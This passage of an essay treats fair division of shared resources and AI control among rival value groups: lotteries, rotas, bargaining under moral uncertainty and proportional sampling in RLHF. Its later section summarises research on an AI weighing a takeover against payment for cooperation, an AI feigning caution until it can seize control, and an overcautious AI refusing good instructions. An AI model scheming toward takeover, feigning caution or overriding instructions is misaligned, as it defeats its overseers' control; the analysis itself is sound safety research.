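| Proportional, but only after each project has used half the AI's yearly capacity | 20, 0 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |

With diminishing returns, Jensen's inequality implies that a sure share is worth more than the same chance of everything. Whether a rota has the same advantage depends on why returns diminish. If hospitals can test only so many new drugs a year, much of the research in the health group's six years will be wasted, and a rota is no better than the lottery's average. If returns diminish because the group starts with the easiest diseases, it doesn't matter when the research happens, and a rota is as good as a split.

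Fixed overheads have the opposite effect. In the last row, a project needs half the AI's capacity each year just to keep going. The climate group's 40 per cent is useless, and the health group has only 10 per cent left for useful work. Taking turns lets each group run its project at full scale. If each project also had to start from scratch after every handover, long turns would be better than short ones.

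Careers have similar problems of scale. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes a student with 60 per cent credence that poverty is the priority and 40 per cent that reducing the risk of human extinction is. If she split her career in those proportions between international development and AI safety research, she would be unlikely to have much success in either. Plant suggests that she specialise in one and give considerably more of her donations to the other.

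Some choices can't be split. Suppose the groups can afford to build only one successor to their AI, and it must specialise in either biology or climate modelling. Taking turns requires a series of similar choices, so for a single choice only a lottery gives each group its proportional weight.

But the groups may not want proportional weight. Plant imagines a diner with 40 per cent credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60 per cent that it is fine. A meal that is 60 per cent meat would be nearly as bad as a full portion on the first view and barely better than a salad on the second. A 60–40 draw also doesn't account for how much more the choice matters on the first view. Plant would have the diner order the salad and do more charity work later as compensation for the second view.

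In a rota, going first can be an advantage. Suppose both groups are impatient and value each year of control 10 per cent less than the year before. If the health group takes the first six years, it gets about 72 per cent of the total value by its own reckoning, and the climate group gets 28 per cent. If the climate group takes the first four years instead, it gets about 53 per cent. Very short turns would nearly remove this advantage. If only the health group is impatient, both groups can gain from letting it go first in exchange for some of its later years.

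Going first also lets a group do things that nobody can undo. The health group could run the AI on cheap coal power for six years, and much of the carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere long after its turn ended. The group might also refuse to hand over control. The climate group could insist on going first, or accept a later turn only if the health group agrees to limits on what it may do.

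Coal power causes trouble under a split too, because emissions from the health group's 60 per cent would also affect the other side. A split gives each side control of its own share, but it doesn't protect either side from the effects of what the other does.

Some risks affect everybody. Suppose health research includes work on dangerous viruses, and each year the programme runs, however small it is, there is a 1 per cent chance of a leak that causes a global catastrophe. Under a split, the programme runs every year, so the risk over ten years is about 9.6 per cent. Under a rota, it runs for six of those years, and the risk is about 5.9 per cent. Under a lottery, it has a 60 per cent chance of running for all ten years and otherwise never runs, so the risk is about 5.7 per cent.

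Division is more dangerous still if it gives some power to a group with monstrous values. A group with 1 per cent of the claims has a 99 per cent chance of getting nothing in a lottery, but a division guarantees it 1 per cent of the resources. That share could be much safer than letting the group win everything, but only if it is too small for the group to do serious harm to everyone else.

### Dividing first and trading afterwards

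Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that a person under moral uncertainty should start by dividing her resources among moral theories in proportion to her credence in each. They imagine that each theory has a representative who owns its share. The representatives can spend their shares separately or make deals. If no deal would benefit them all, the split stands.

Dividing resources in proportion to credence gives a different answer from maximising expected choiceworthiness. Suppose a donor has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which deworming pills for distant children do five times as much good per dollar as local soup kitchens, and 40 per cent in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she can compare the two theories' values on one scale, every dollar she moves from soup kitchens to deworming raises the expected total, so she should give everything to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues,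 like many donors, find a 60–40 split more attractive.

Splitting the budget also gives a different result from bargaining with a lottery as the fallback. Suppose that on the banker's health theory value rises with the square root of spending, while on her climate theory it rises in proportion to spending. The health representative values a 60 per cent chance of the whole budget the same as a guaranteed 36 per cent of it. Lloyd points out that this weakens her bargaining position, and the Nash solution gives health only about half the money. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less because it implies more risk aversion. If the fallback is a 60–40 split, the health representative can keep her 60 per cent.

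The representatives will sometimes agree to abandon the split. In one of Kaczmarek and colleagues' examples, a donor is torn between a theory on which creating more happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. The first theory favours a fertility charity, the second favours a contraception charity, and malaria nets have some value on both. Giving all the money to either the fertility or the contraception charity is worth 10 on the theory that favours it and −10 on the other, while giving it all to malaria nets is worth 3 on both.

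An even split is worth 0 on both theories because the two charities cancel out, as the rival gun control donations do in Ord's example. A 60–40 split is worth 2 on the stronger theory and −2 on the weaker one. Both representatives would therefore rather give everything to malaria nets. The stronger theory's representative would agree to this if her share of the money was below 65 per cent. Above that, she would do better by outspending the other side.

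Deals can also cover spending at different times. Lloyd describes a person who is equally confident in two theories and receives 100 units to spend now and another 100 later. The first theory's best project is available only now, and the second theory's only later. The theories' representatives start with an equal split of each sum, which is worth 750 according to each theory. They then trade so that the first controls all the spending now and the second controls it all later, which is worth 1,100 according to each.

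Lloyd would not hold a person to such a deal if she changed her mind. If she lost confidence in the second theory after the first payment, he would work out again what the representatives would have agreed to if she had always held her current beliefs. This makes sense for one person, who should not have to act on beliefs she has given up. But rival groups could hardly trade over time on these terms, because a group that gave up its early turn might lose its later one just by losing supporters.

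### When the resources come in one piece

For choices that can't be split, Lloyd gives each representative lottery tickets instead of shares, in proportion to the person's credence in the theory it represents. Before the draw, the representatives can trade tickets or promise to make the same choice whoever wins.

If a resource comes in several pieces, Lloyd would hold a separate draw for each. Suppose the AI's yearly capacity came in ten blocks, and the health group had a 60 per cent chance of winning each one. It would get between five and seven blocks about two thirds of the time. With 10,000 blocks, its share would be between 59 and 61 per cent about 96 per cent of the time. Many small draws therefore give nearly the same result as a 60–40 split, while a single draw gives everything to one group.

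Kaczmarek and colleagues also consider lottery tickets, using a case where splitting the resource itself would fail. Giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and canaries in another, and you have only enough bricks to save the animals in one shaft. If you divide the bricks between the shafts, water will wash the bricks in and kill every animal. You are torn between a theory on which all the animals count equally and one on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

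| Option | Value if all count equally | Value if canaries count a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for which shaft to block | 15 | 7.5 |

Each representative would rather block neither shaft than toss the coin, so they promise to leave both open whoever wins. Given these scores, a representative with more than 60 per cent of the tickets would prefer the draw and refuse to make this promise.

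When no such deal is possible, the tickets can lead to disturbing results. Suppose you could stop a runaway trolley from killing two people by pushing one man into its path, and you have 10 per cent credence in a theory on which you should. With lottery tickets, there is a 10 per cent chance that you push him. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that one of them finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version, in which the representatives bargain as if the draw were real, but you then take whichever option had the best chance of winning, which here is not to push the man.

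The second version resembles Newberry and Ord's pretend lottery, and real groups would see through it in the same way.

Kaczmarek and colleagues also respond to the worry that the outcome of a bargain depends on how decisions are combined. They suggest combining all the decisions a person can make at the same time. Jenny can decide whom to save and where to give her money at the same time, so she should treat these as one choice and take the option that is good on both theories. No one can plan a whole lifetime at once, so she never has to combine a lifetime of decisions. When two groups negotiate, how much they can settle in one negotiation depends partly on how much each is willing to discuss.

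### The coin that is as good as a split

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a case they call "splitting the pot" to object that the Nash solution is indifferent between a split and a coin toss. Suppose James, the donor torn between poverty and animal welfare, has credences of 60–40, and that on each theory value rises in proportion to spending on its preferred cause. A 60–40 split of the budget is worth 60 on the first theory and 40 on the second. A weighted coin toss that gives the whole budget to poverty with a 60 per cent chance, and otherwise to animals, has the same average values: 0.6 × 100 = 60 and 0.4 × 100 = 40. The Nash solution depends only on these averages, so it can't rank the split above the coin toss.

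Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give two possible explanations for why people who want to split their donations would be less happy with the coin. Value may not rise in proportion to spending, in which case maximising expected choiceworthiness could also justify a split. Or splitting may be no better than giving everything to one cause, even though it feels better.

Lloyd is less sure that the coin is unacceptable. Like Kaczmarek and colleagues, he starts from a proportional split, which gives the representatives no reason to switch to the coin. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because if value is proportional to spending, the representatives would be indifferent between the two.

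Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a possible defence of the coin toss, that if a great many donors each tossed a coin, their donations would add up to nearly the same split. They reply that this uses an answer about one person's uncertainty to solve a different problem, coordination among many people. The defence is weaker still for a single shared AI, because there is only one toss.

A group that prefers splitting the resources to tossing a coin for them may have diminishing returns. If it instead values resources in proportion to their amount, it must object to something other than its own expected result, such as the unfairness of an outcome in which somebody gets nothing.

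### Giving different regions of space to different values

Dividing space could give rival groups much more than their proportional shares if they want different parts of it. In Forethought's example, people with ordinary tastes keep the Milky Way and total utilitarians settle the other reachable galaxies. Suppose the first group has 60 per cent of the claims and cares 100 times as much about the Milky Way as about everything else, while the second has the opposite preference. Splitting every region 60–40 would give the first group 60 per cent of what it wants and the second 40 per cent, whereas letting each group take the part it prefers would give both about 99 per cent.

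Dividing control by time would suit them less well. If people with ordinary tastes controlled everything for the first million years and the utilitarians everything afterwards, the utilitarians would eventually take over Earth too. Distant regions also suit the utilitarians better than they would suit most people, because the farthest will take billions of years to reach.

To find such a division, the groups have to reveal which regions they want, and each may have a reason to lie. *Envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof division of a heterogeneous good between two agents* (2026) studies two parties with equal claims to a good whose parts differ, such as a strip of land. Each party has a halfway point, where a cut would leave two pieces that it values equally.

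Suppose the strip is 100 kilometres long, and the first party's halfway point is 30 kilometres from the western end and the second party's is 60. If a judge cuts midway between them, at 45 kilometres, and gives the western piece to the first party, each party gets more than half of the value by its own measure. But the first party could claim that its halfway point was at 58 kilometres and move the cut to 59. The paper proves that if a party might have any of three or more halfway points, no rule can be strategyproof, efficient and envy-free (neither party prefers the other's piece) all at once, though a rule can have any two of these properties.

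A more basic objection is that some people care about what happens everywhere. Suppose the animal welfarists have 40 per cent of the claims and the ecologists have 60. If the welfarists care about the total amount of suffering, ending it on 40 per cent of the land is worth as much to them as a 40 per cent chance of ending it everywhere. But if they think only ending it everywhere has any value, dividing the land gives them nothing, while a lottery gives them a 40 per cent chance of getting what they want.

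Such absolute views may be rare. People who want to reduce suffering usually care how much there is, and one planet is a tiny part of the reachable universe. They might accept wild ecosystems on Earth in return for a guarantee that nobody recreates them elsewhere. The ecologists would lose little if the ecosystems they wanted to keep were Earth's own.

Dividing resources doesn't settle a conflict in which both sides want the same place, even if there are distant galaxies to share. Some religious Jews hope to see a Third Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where the al-Aqsa Mosque now stands, and Muslims would mourn the mosque's destruction. Neither community would regard a replica on another planet as a substitute, and taking turns would mean demolishing one building to make room for the other.

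## Proportional sampling in AI trained on many people's judgments

A language model can answer the same question millions of times, so rival groups can divide its answers even if they can't divide the model. Suppose an AI company trains a model on the judgments of many people, 60 per cent of them ecologists and 40 per cent animal welfarists. Landowners around the world then ask the model what to do with their wild land. The ecologists want it to advise leaving the land alone, and the animal welfarists want it to advise reducing the animals' suffering. The model could give the ecologists' advice every time, or it could give their advice 60 per cent of the time and the animal welfarists' advice the other 40 per cent.

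### How training settles on one answer

Companies usually start with a base model, which has learned to predict text, and adjust it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies at a time and pick the one they prefer. Engineers use these choices to fit a reward model, which can score any reply. They then train the language model to give high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model.

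In the usual method, the gap between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. A 60–40 vote for the ecologists' advice gives odds of 1.5. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, ideally, training makes the model's probability of giving a reply proportional to the base model's probability multiplied by e^(s × score), where s is the strength of the training. If the base model gives both kinds of advice equally often, the odds after training are 1.5^s. The model then gives the ecologists' advice 60 per cent of the time at a strength of 1, 88 per cent at 5 and 98 per cent at 10.

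Without the penalty, even the smallest majority gets its answer every time, as Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. A few changed votes could then reverse all the model's advice.

With more than two possible replies, RLHF doesn't always favour the majority's first choice. Under ideal conditions, the reward model ranks replies by the share of comparisons they win, a voting rule called the Borda count. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. Blue is the majority's favourite, but red wins seven of its ten comparisons and blue only six. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from such a population, and after RLHF it almost always answered "red".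 When they removed green from the options, it almost always answered "blue".

Maura-Rivero and colleagues count this as a failure. A supporter of compromise might like the choice of red, since nobody ranks it last. But a method is hard to defend if it selects red only when the list includes green, which nobody ranks first.

### Giving each answer as often as people favour it

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Each reply from such a model is a new random ballot. Over a million replies, the share giving the ecologists' advice would fall between 59.9 and 60.1 per cent about 96 per cent of the time. This is much like time-sharing with very short turns.

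Base models tend to come closer to proportional sampling than models that have had further training. Sorensen and colleagues compared several older models' answers with surveys, on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. The distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 before further training to 0.53 after it for Llama 2 13B, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. A likely reason is that a base model learns to imitate text by many writers, and the best way to predict varied answers is to give each one its true probability.

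In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) used the same principle to train Llama-3.2 1B on survey results. One question was what priority the US government should give to increasing education spending. About 54 per cent of respondents called it a top priority and 34 per cent called it important but not a top priority, so the training rewarded the model for giving those answers the same probabilities. On questions the model had not seen, its average distance from the survey results, by a different measure, fell from 0.22 to 0.13 after training. Simply making all its answers more random by the same amount reduced the distance to 0.17.

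The method worked less well on open-ended questions from the game show *Family Feud*. The average distance between the model's answers and people's fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67, where 1 means no overlap, and the model lost some of its creative ability. Larger models might do better, but matching a survey is easier when the survey lists the possible answers.

Like other random ballots, proportional sampling requires someone to decide whose views count and which answers to rule out as harmful, as Sorensen and colleagues note. A landowner who dislikes the first answer can also keep asking until the model gives the other one, so people may not follow the answers in the same proportions as the model gives them.

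### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose a different use of chance, the maximal lottery. It assigns probabilities to the possible answers so that, if you draw one answer from it and one from any other lottery, a randomly chosen person is at least as likely to prefer the first as the second. They prove that this lottery is the target of Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer to those of any competing model.

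The maximal lottery mixes answers only when no answer beats every other by a majority. The ecologists' answer has 60 per cent support, so the maximal lottery would give it every time, while a random ballot would give the welfarists' answer 40 per cent of the time.

Suppose land developers join the two groups and would rather preserve the land than reform it because tourists will pay to see it.

| Group | Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
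|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecologists | 45% | Preserve | Reform | Develop |
| Welfarists | 35% | Reform | Develop | Preserve |
| Developers | 20% | Develop | Preserve | Reform |

Preservation beats reform by 65 to 35, reform beats development by 80 to 20, and development beats preservation by 55 to 45. In a three-way cycle like this, the maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two.

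| Option | Random ballot | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | 45% | 60% |
| Reform | 35% | 10% |
| Develop | 20% | 30% |

Against a rival that always chooses preservation, the lottery loses by 30 points in the 10 per cent of cases where it picks reform and wins by 10 points in the 30 per cent where it picks development. The losses and wins cancel out exactly, and the same happens if the rival always picks reform or always picks development.

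Reform has more first-choice support than development but only a third of its probability, because the maximal lottery depends on which options beat which others head-to-head, and by how much. The maximal lottery can leave a large minority with very little. Voters can also gain by lying about their preferences, as Gibbard's theorem implies, which they can't do under a random ballot.

In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' test of a cycle, three equal groups ranked three colours. A model trained by a form of Nash learning gave each colour about a third of the time, while one trained by RLHF always answered "green". A random ballot would also have given each colour a third of the time, so this test can't distinguish the two lotteries. The earlier test with five people does distinguish them, because the model trained by Nash learning answered "blue" almost every time, whereas a random ballot would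 have picked red 40 per cent of the time.

### Estimating support from comparisons

A company that wants to sample answers proportionally needs to know how many people rank each answer first, but the usual training data only compare answers in pairs. Kim and colleagues prove that these comparisons aren't enough. Suppose half the population ranks preservation first, reform second and development last, and the other half has the reverse ranking. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it also would if equal numbers of people held each of the six possible rankings. A random ballot would never pick reform in the first population but would pick it a third of the time in the second.

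Kim and colleagues instead estimate the largest share of people who could rank each option first. If only 35 per cent of people prefer reform to preservation, no more than 35 per cent can rank reform first. An option's ceiling is therefore its lowest vote share against any other option, and their method gives each option a probability proportional to its ceiling. In the cycle above, the ceilings are 45, 35 and 20 per cent, the same as the probabilities in a random ballot. In the 50–50 example, all three ceilings are 50 per cent, so each option gets a probability of one third.

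An option's probability is provably at least its true first-choice share divided by the sum of the ceilings. If the ceilings add up to 150 per cent, the first choice of half the population has at least a one-in-three chance. A group's gain from lying is also limited, though not tightly. A group with 20 per cent of the population might be able to raise its favourite's probability to as much as 60 per cent, while a random ballot would hold it to 20 per cent.

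In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF and Nash learning each gave at least one group's favourite no chance of being chosen. The new method gave every group's favourite at least 49 per cent of its proportional share on average. But people preferred its choices to a random film only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for RLHF and 77 per cent for Nash learning.

The results were weaker when Kim and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the colour preferences of 1,000 simulated people. Under the new method, the worst-served group's favourite got only 9 per cent of its proportional share, though a common alternative to RLHF gave it almost nothing. In a test of writing styles, the new method raised the figure from 38 to 50 per cent, but another AI model supplied the judgments. The method protects minorities better than standard training, but in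 a language model it is still much less proportional than a random ballot.

### A blended answer that both groups like

Suppose the model could also give blended advice, such as the earlier compromise over large animals and insects. Each group values its own advice at 1, the other group's at 0 and the blend at 0.8.

| What the model gives | Value to ecologists (60%) | Value to welfarists (40%) | Average per person |
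|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's answer every time | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Sampled answers, 60–40 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Blended answer every time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Both groups prefer the blend to sampling, though the ecologists would do even better under majority rule. Sampling is fairer to the welfarists than majority rule is, but it gives the average person slightly less.

If people always pick the reply they value more, the ecologists' advice beats both the blend and the welfarists' advice by 60 to 40. Strong RLHF training and a maximal lottery would therefore both select the ecologists' advice, and a random ballot would not select the blend either. The comparisons do not show that the ecologists only slightly prefer their own advice to the blend, while the welfarists greatly prefer the blend to the ecologists' advice.

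Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much worse the result can be without this information. In their model, people choose less reliably when they care less about the difference, and β measures how reliable their choices are. If β is 5, ecologists pick their own advice over the blend 73 per cent of the time, while welfarists pick the blend over the ecologists' advice 98 per cent of the time. The blend then wins by 55 to 45. If β is 10, people choose more reliably and the ecologists' advice wins by 53 to 47. More reliable choices can lead to a worse result because they carry less information about how much people care.

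Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value a model could achieve to the average value it does achieve. In the example, choosing the ecologists' advice over the blend gives a ratio of 0.8 to 0.6, or about 1.33. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes one comparison, there are many possible replies, and β is large, no method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2. When β is 5, the limit is about 2.5.

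Their proof uses a small group with strong preferences. Suppose 2.5 per cent of people value one reply at 1 and every other reply at 0, while everyone else values that reply at 0 and every other reply at 0.01. With β at 5, every comparison splits about 50–50. On average, people value the first reply about two and a half times as much as any other, but the data don't distinguish it from the rest.

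Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion. When β is large, the distortion of RLHF can be about twice that of Nash learning even without a penalty for moving away from the base model, and with the penalty it can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when the reward model has scored two replies mostly by comparing them with a third that the base model almost never gives. The choice between the first two then depends on misleading scores.

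These results do not show that Nash learning is fair to minorities. Distortion measures only average value, so a method can do well on it while giving the welfarists nothing. Measuring distortion also requires a common scale for everyone's values.

### Drawing once per task

Sampling becomes harder when an AI agent carries out a plan instead of giving advice. Suppose an agent manages an estate. The ecologists want it to release wolves and let the deer breed freely. The welfarists want it to keep wolves out and give the deer contraceptives so that they don't outgrow their food supply. If the agent draws separately for each decision, it may mix the two plans and produce a result neither group wants. There is a 24 per cent chance that it releases wolves and gives the deer contraceptives, so the deer may die out and the wolves starve. There is another 24 per cent chance that it does neither,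 and the deer multiply until they run out of food.

The problem gets worse as the number of steps increases.

| When the agent draws | Ecologists' whole plan | Welfarists' whole plan | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once for the task | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| At each of 2 steps | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| At each of 5 steps | 8% | 1% | 91% |

If a mixed plan is worth nothing, drawing at each of five steps lowers the ecologists' expected value from 0.6 to 0.08 and the welfarists' from 0.4 to 0.01. The agent should therefore draw once at the start and follow the result throughout the task. A coherent blended plan that both groups value at 0.8 would be better still, but drawing at each step is unlikely to produce one.

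An agent that takes its earlier steps into account may avoid some bad mixtures even without one draw that settles the whole task, because once it has released the wolves, it is more likely to leave the deer alone. But training it to match survey percentages on each question separately would not teach it to do this. Halpern and colleagues describe a more suitable method that fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the population's. Each reward model produces a model that behaves consistently, so an agent could draw one at the start of a task and use it throughout.

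Longer tasks mean fewer draws, so the results average out less. If the agent manages 20 estates and draws once for each, the ecologists will get between 8 and 16 of them about 96 per cent of the time. Their share would vary much less over a million replies. If wolves can cross from one estate to the next, the agent may need a single draw for the whole region.

Some decisions, such as setting the aims of the only successor anyone will ever build, allow only one draw, so outcomes can't average out across draws. The same is true if a company draws one group before training and builds the model entirely on that group's judgments, because all the model's replies, even a million of them, will follow from that one draw.

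## Value systems that gain little from compromise

A negotiated compromise insures the parties against getting nothing. That insurance is valuable to a party with diminishing returns to resources, worthless to one with linear returns, and harmful to one with increasing returns. Defenders of a lottery and defenders of compromise therefore disagree first about how much the parties with power will value additional resources.

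### When a share and a chance are worth the same

A party with linear returns is indifferent between a guaranteed share w and a probability w of controlling everything, because both have an expected value of w for any w.

Any loss in making the deal then gives the party a reason to prefer the gamble. Suppose two linear parties with equal claims would have to use 4 per cent of all resources to monitor each other. Each half would be worth 0.48, so both would prefer a draw that used no resources. But they would still prefer the deal to a war that destroyed a tenth of the resources, because an even chance of winning the rest would be worth only 0.45.

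Few people today treat money this way, but that could change if advanced AI makes them very rich. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* describes a person with two kinds of private wants. Everyday goods give her value equal to the square root of what she spends on them. Simulated copies of herself give her a constant 0.025 units of value per dollar. She spends her first $400 on everyday goods and the rest on copies.

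| Total at stake | Value of a guaranteed half | Value of an even chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 14.1 | 10 |
| $1 million | 12,510 | 12,505 |

At $400, the guaranteed half is worth 41 per cent more than the gamble. At $1 million, the difference is only 0.04 per cent, and a small negotiating cost would outweigh it. The timing of a bargain therefore matters. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that such people might get most of what they want from a bargain now, but would be much harder to satisfy once they were rich.

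Some moral views are also close to linear in practice, even if they hold that extra happy lives add less and less value as the universe fills up with them. If the universe already contains far more value than any one group could add, the group's contribution barely changes the total, so each life it adds is worth almost as much as the last. Forethought adds that linear parties may end up with most of the resources, since they are more willing to give up safe resources near Earth for distant ones that aliens might already occupy.

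### When half is worth less than half

For Tomasik's believer in giant happy brains, value rises with the square of the matter used. If M is all the matter within reach, a 50% chance of getting it is worth M²/2, twice as much as a guaranteed half, which is worth (M/2)², or M²/4.

The gamble's advantage over a guaranteed share is larger for weaker parties. A chance w of everything is worth wM² and a guaranteed share w is worth w²M², so the gamble is worth 1/w times as much. A party with a tenth of the claims would value the gamble ten times as highly as its share.

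For this party, the certainty equivalent of a chance w is the square root of w, so it would want about 71 per cent of everything to give up an even chance. Two such parties would together demand 141 per cent, and ten with equal chances would demand 316 per cent, so no division could satisfy either group.

The quadratic party might still be able to make a deal with a party of the opposite kind. The square-root party from the case for compromise would accept anything over 25 per cent in place of an even chance, and the quadratic party needs about 71 per cent. These add up to 96 per cent, which leaves a little to share. If the quadratic party gets 73 per cent and the square-root party 27, they score about 0.53 and 0.52, compared with 0.5 each from the draw. A linear party could not reach a similar deal with the quadratic party because it would want at least 50 per cent.

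Parties with convex returns can also trade resources in one circumstance for resources in another. The online essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes two friends, Amicus and Vespasian, who will either each receive 10 gold pieces or each receive 40, with equal probability. Suppose Amicus values gold by its square root and Vespasian by its square. Vespasian promises to give Amicus 5 pieces if they each receive 10, and Amicus promises to give Vespasian 5 if they each receive 40. This narrows the gap between Amicus's two outcomes and widens Vespasian's, so both expected scores rise, Amicus's from 4.74 to 4.89 and Vespasian's from 850 to 1,025.

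Two parties with strongly convex utilities would both prefer a gamble for everything to a guaranteed share of the same expected size. A commenter on the essay suggests that they would trade by tossing a coin weighted by their relative power, with the loser handing over everything. Their negotiation would thus end in a lottery over control, and a rule that forced them to compromise would lower the expected utility of both.

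Two arguments support Tomasik's view that such parties are rare. People and organisations usually do the most valuable things first, so later resources go to less valuable projects. Another commenter points out that a party that keeps staking everything will almost certainly lose it. After ten even bets, its chance of having anything left is about one in a thousand. An AI could still have convex returns. The essay suggests that developers may have to reward an AI more and more strongly for small improvements once the easy ones are gone, but leaves open whether this would give the AI convex goals.

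### Economies of scale and thresholds

A party with ordinary values can also have convex returns if its projects need a lot of resources to start. Suppose a group must spend 20 per cent of all resources on research before it can build anything, and every unit after that is equally useful. The group would have 80 per cent left to build with if it controlled everything, but only 30 per cent if it controlled half. If full control is worth 1, a guaranteed half is therefore worth 0.375, and an even chance of full control is worth 0.5.

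If a project has a minimum size, a party's preference between compromise and a lottery depends on whether its share would be large enough. Suppose a group wants only one project, which needs 60 per cent of the resources. Any less is worthless to the group, and it has no use for more. A compromise that gives it half is therefore worth nothing to it, so it prefers the lottery. If the project needed only 40 per cent, half would be enough, and the group would do better to accept the compromise than to gamble.

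Two groups that each need 60 per cent can do better than a lottery for everything by drawing lots for 60 per cent and giving the loser the other 40. The winner gives up nothing it can use, and the loser may find some second-best use for its share.

A commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* suggests a much larger threshold. A party might care mostly about a physics breakthrough that would open up vast new resources. It would want enough to do the research, perhaps a few galaxies, but would have little reason to gamble for more.

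### The price of an AI's cooperation

An AI with its own aims is also a rival for control. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an AI that was meant to follow instructions but came out of training wanting to make paperclips. It can try to seize control, which is a gamble for everything, or cooperate in return for a payment it can spend on paperclips. The payment is a compromise between the AI and the people who run it.

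Suppose the AI thinks a takeover has a 50 per cent chance of success and that failure would leave it with nothing. If it values resources linearly, it will cooperate only if promised more than half of the universe's resources, even if it is sure that people will keep their promise. If it thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that they will, it will want 98 per cent. Forethought points out that giving up so large a share would be ruinous, that a promise to do so would be hard to believe, and that the share would put the AI in a good position to take the rest.

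Forethought therefore proposes training AIs to have sharply diminishing returns. Its example is an AI that values w dollars at u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w). This utility can never exceed 1, however large w becomes, so an even chance of the whole universe is worth 0.5. A payment of x dollars that the AI expects to receive with 51 per cent probability is better if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which is true when x is more than 100 times the natural logarithm of 51, or about $393. Forethought gives the figure as about $394, and converts it into a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. If the coefficient in the formula were 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the payment would have to be about $3.94 million, which is still a tiny part of the universe.

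No promised reward will work if the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to keep their promise. If full control is worth 1 to the AI, a takeover with a 52 per cent chance of success is worth 0.52, while a promise it trusts at 51 per cent is worth at most 0.51. Forethought accepts that its proposal would not restrain an AI that was almost certain to win. It hopes to get useful work from earlier, weaker AIs, including research on making later ones safe.

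An AI can also be too cautious. Given a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10, the example AI would still prefer the 51 per cent chance of $394, but an AI with a much higher coefficient would try to steal the $10.

An AI that is cautious about its own resources could still take risks for a principal with linear or convex returns, if the principal rewarded it for bargaining as boldly as the principal would. Forethought compares such an AI to a hedge fund trader, who may be cautious with personal savings but earns bonuses for taking sensible risks with the fund's money.

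### Can developers train an AI to be cautious?

In one method Forethought suggests, developers offer the AI real choices, such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. They reward it for choosing as the formula requires, run any lottery it picks, and let it spend the winnings, subject to safety checks. Because the formula gives the right answer to every choice, developers can reward caution more accurately than they can reward an AI for following complicated instructions.

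Early results suggest that language models can be trained to be risk-averse. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used written descriptions of a desired character to make Qwen and Gemma models (9 to 31 billion parameters) more cautious, including in situations unlike those in training. The amount of training text mattered far more than any other factor tested. The paper leaves open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for anyone to buy the models' cooperation, and whether people should be comfortable having created such agents.

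The main objection is that caution about small sums may not carry over to a chance of ruling the world. Forethought reports early experiments in which the caution models learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. But developers can't safely give an AI a real opportunity to take over and see what it does. An AI that already had ambitious goals and understood its situation might also pretend to be cautious until it had a chance to take over. Forethought hopes to train AIs to be cautious before they can scheme, since caution is simpler to learn than following instructions well.

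Caution could also have bad effects. Forethought imagines an AI that cares only about human welfare and receives an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but would slightly raise the risk of a hellish future. A very cautious AI might refuse, or even try to wipe out humanity to rule out a worse fate. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of caution with the goal of maximising welfare. Training an AI to be cautious could also give it an undesirable character, because models learn from human writing, where people who avoid risks may often be timid or full of regret.

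Forethought argues that a clever AI would not necessarily abandon such odd preferences on reflection, because they are consistent. Nobody could exploit the AI by offering it a series of trades that left it worse off by its own standards. Many people would refuse a favourable bet if they could make it only once, but accept it if they could make it a thousand times. But if an AI with this utility function would refuse each of a set of independent bets, it would also refuse the whole set.

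Caution may also just postpone a takeover. A cautious AI might wait until it was almost sure to win, while a bolder one might try early, fail, and alert people to the danger. This is a reason to use the period of cooperation to make later systems safe rather than treat it as a permanent settlement.

If the training worked, compromise with AIs would require giving up much less. It would not change the values of the human groups who share an AI, so the question of linear returns would remain for them.

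### Why demanding views blend badly

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought doubts that parties with linear returns could gain much from blending their aims. Its doubts are strongest for demanding views, according to which only a narrow range of outcomes achieves most of the possible value.

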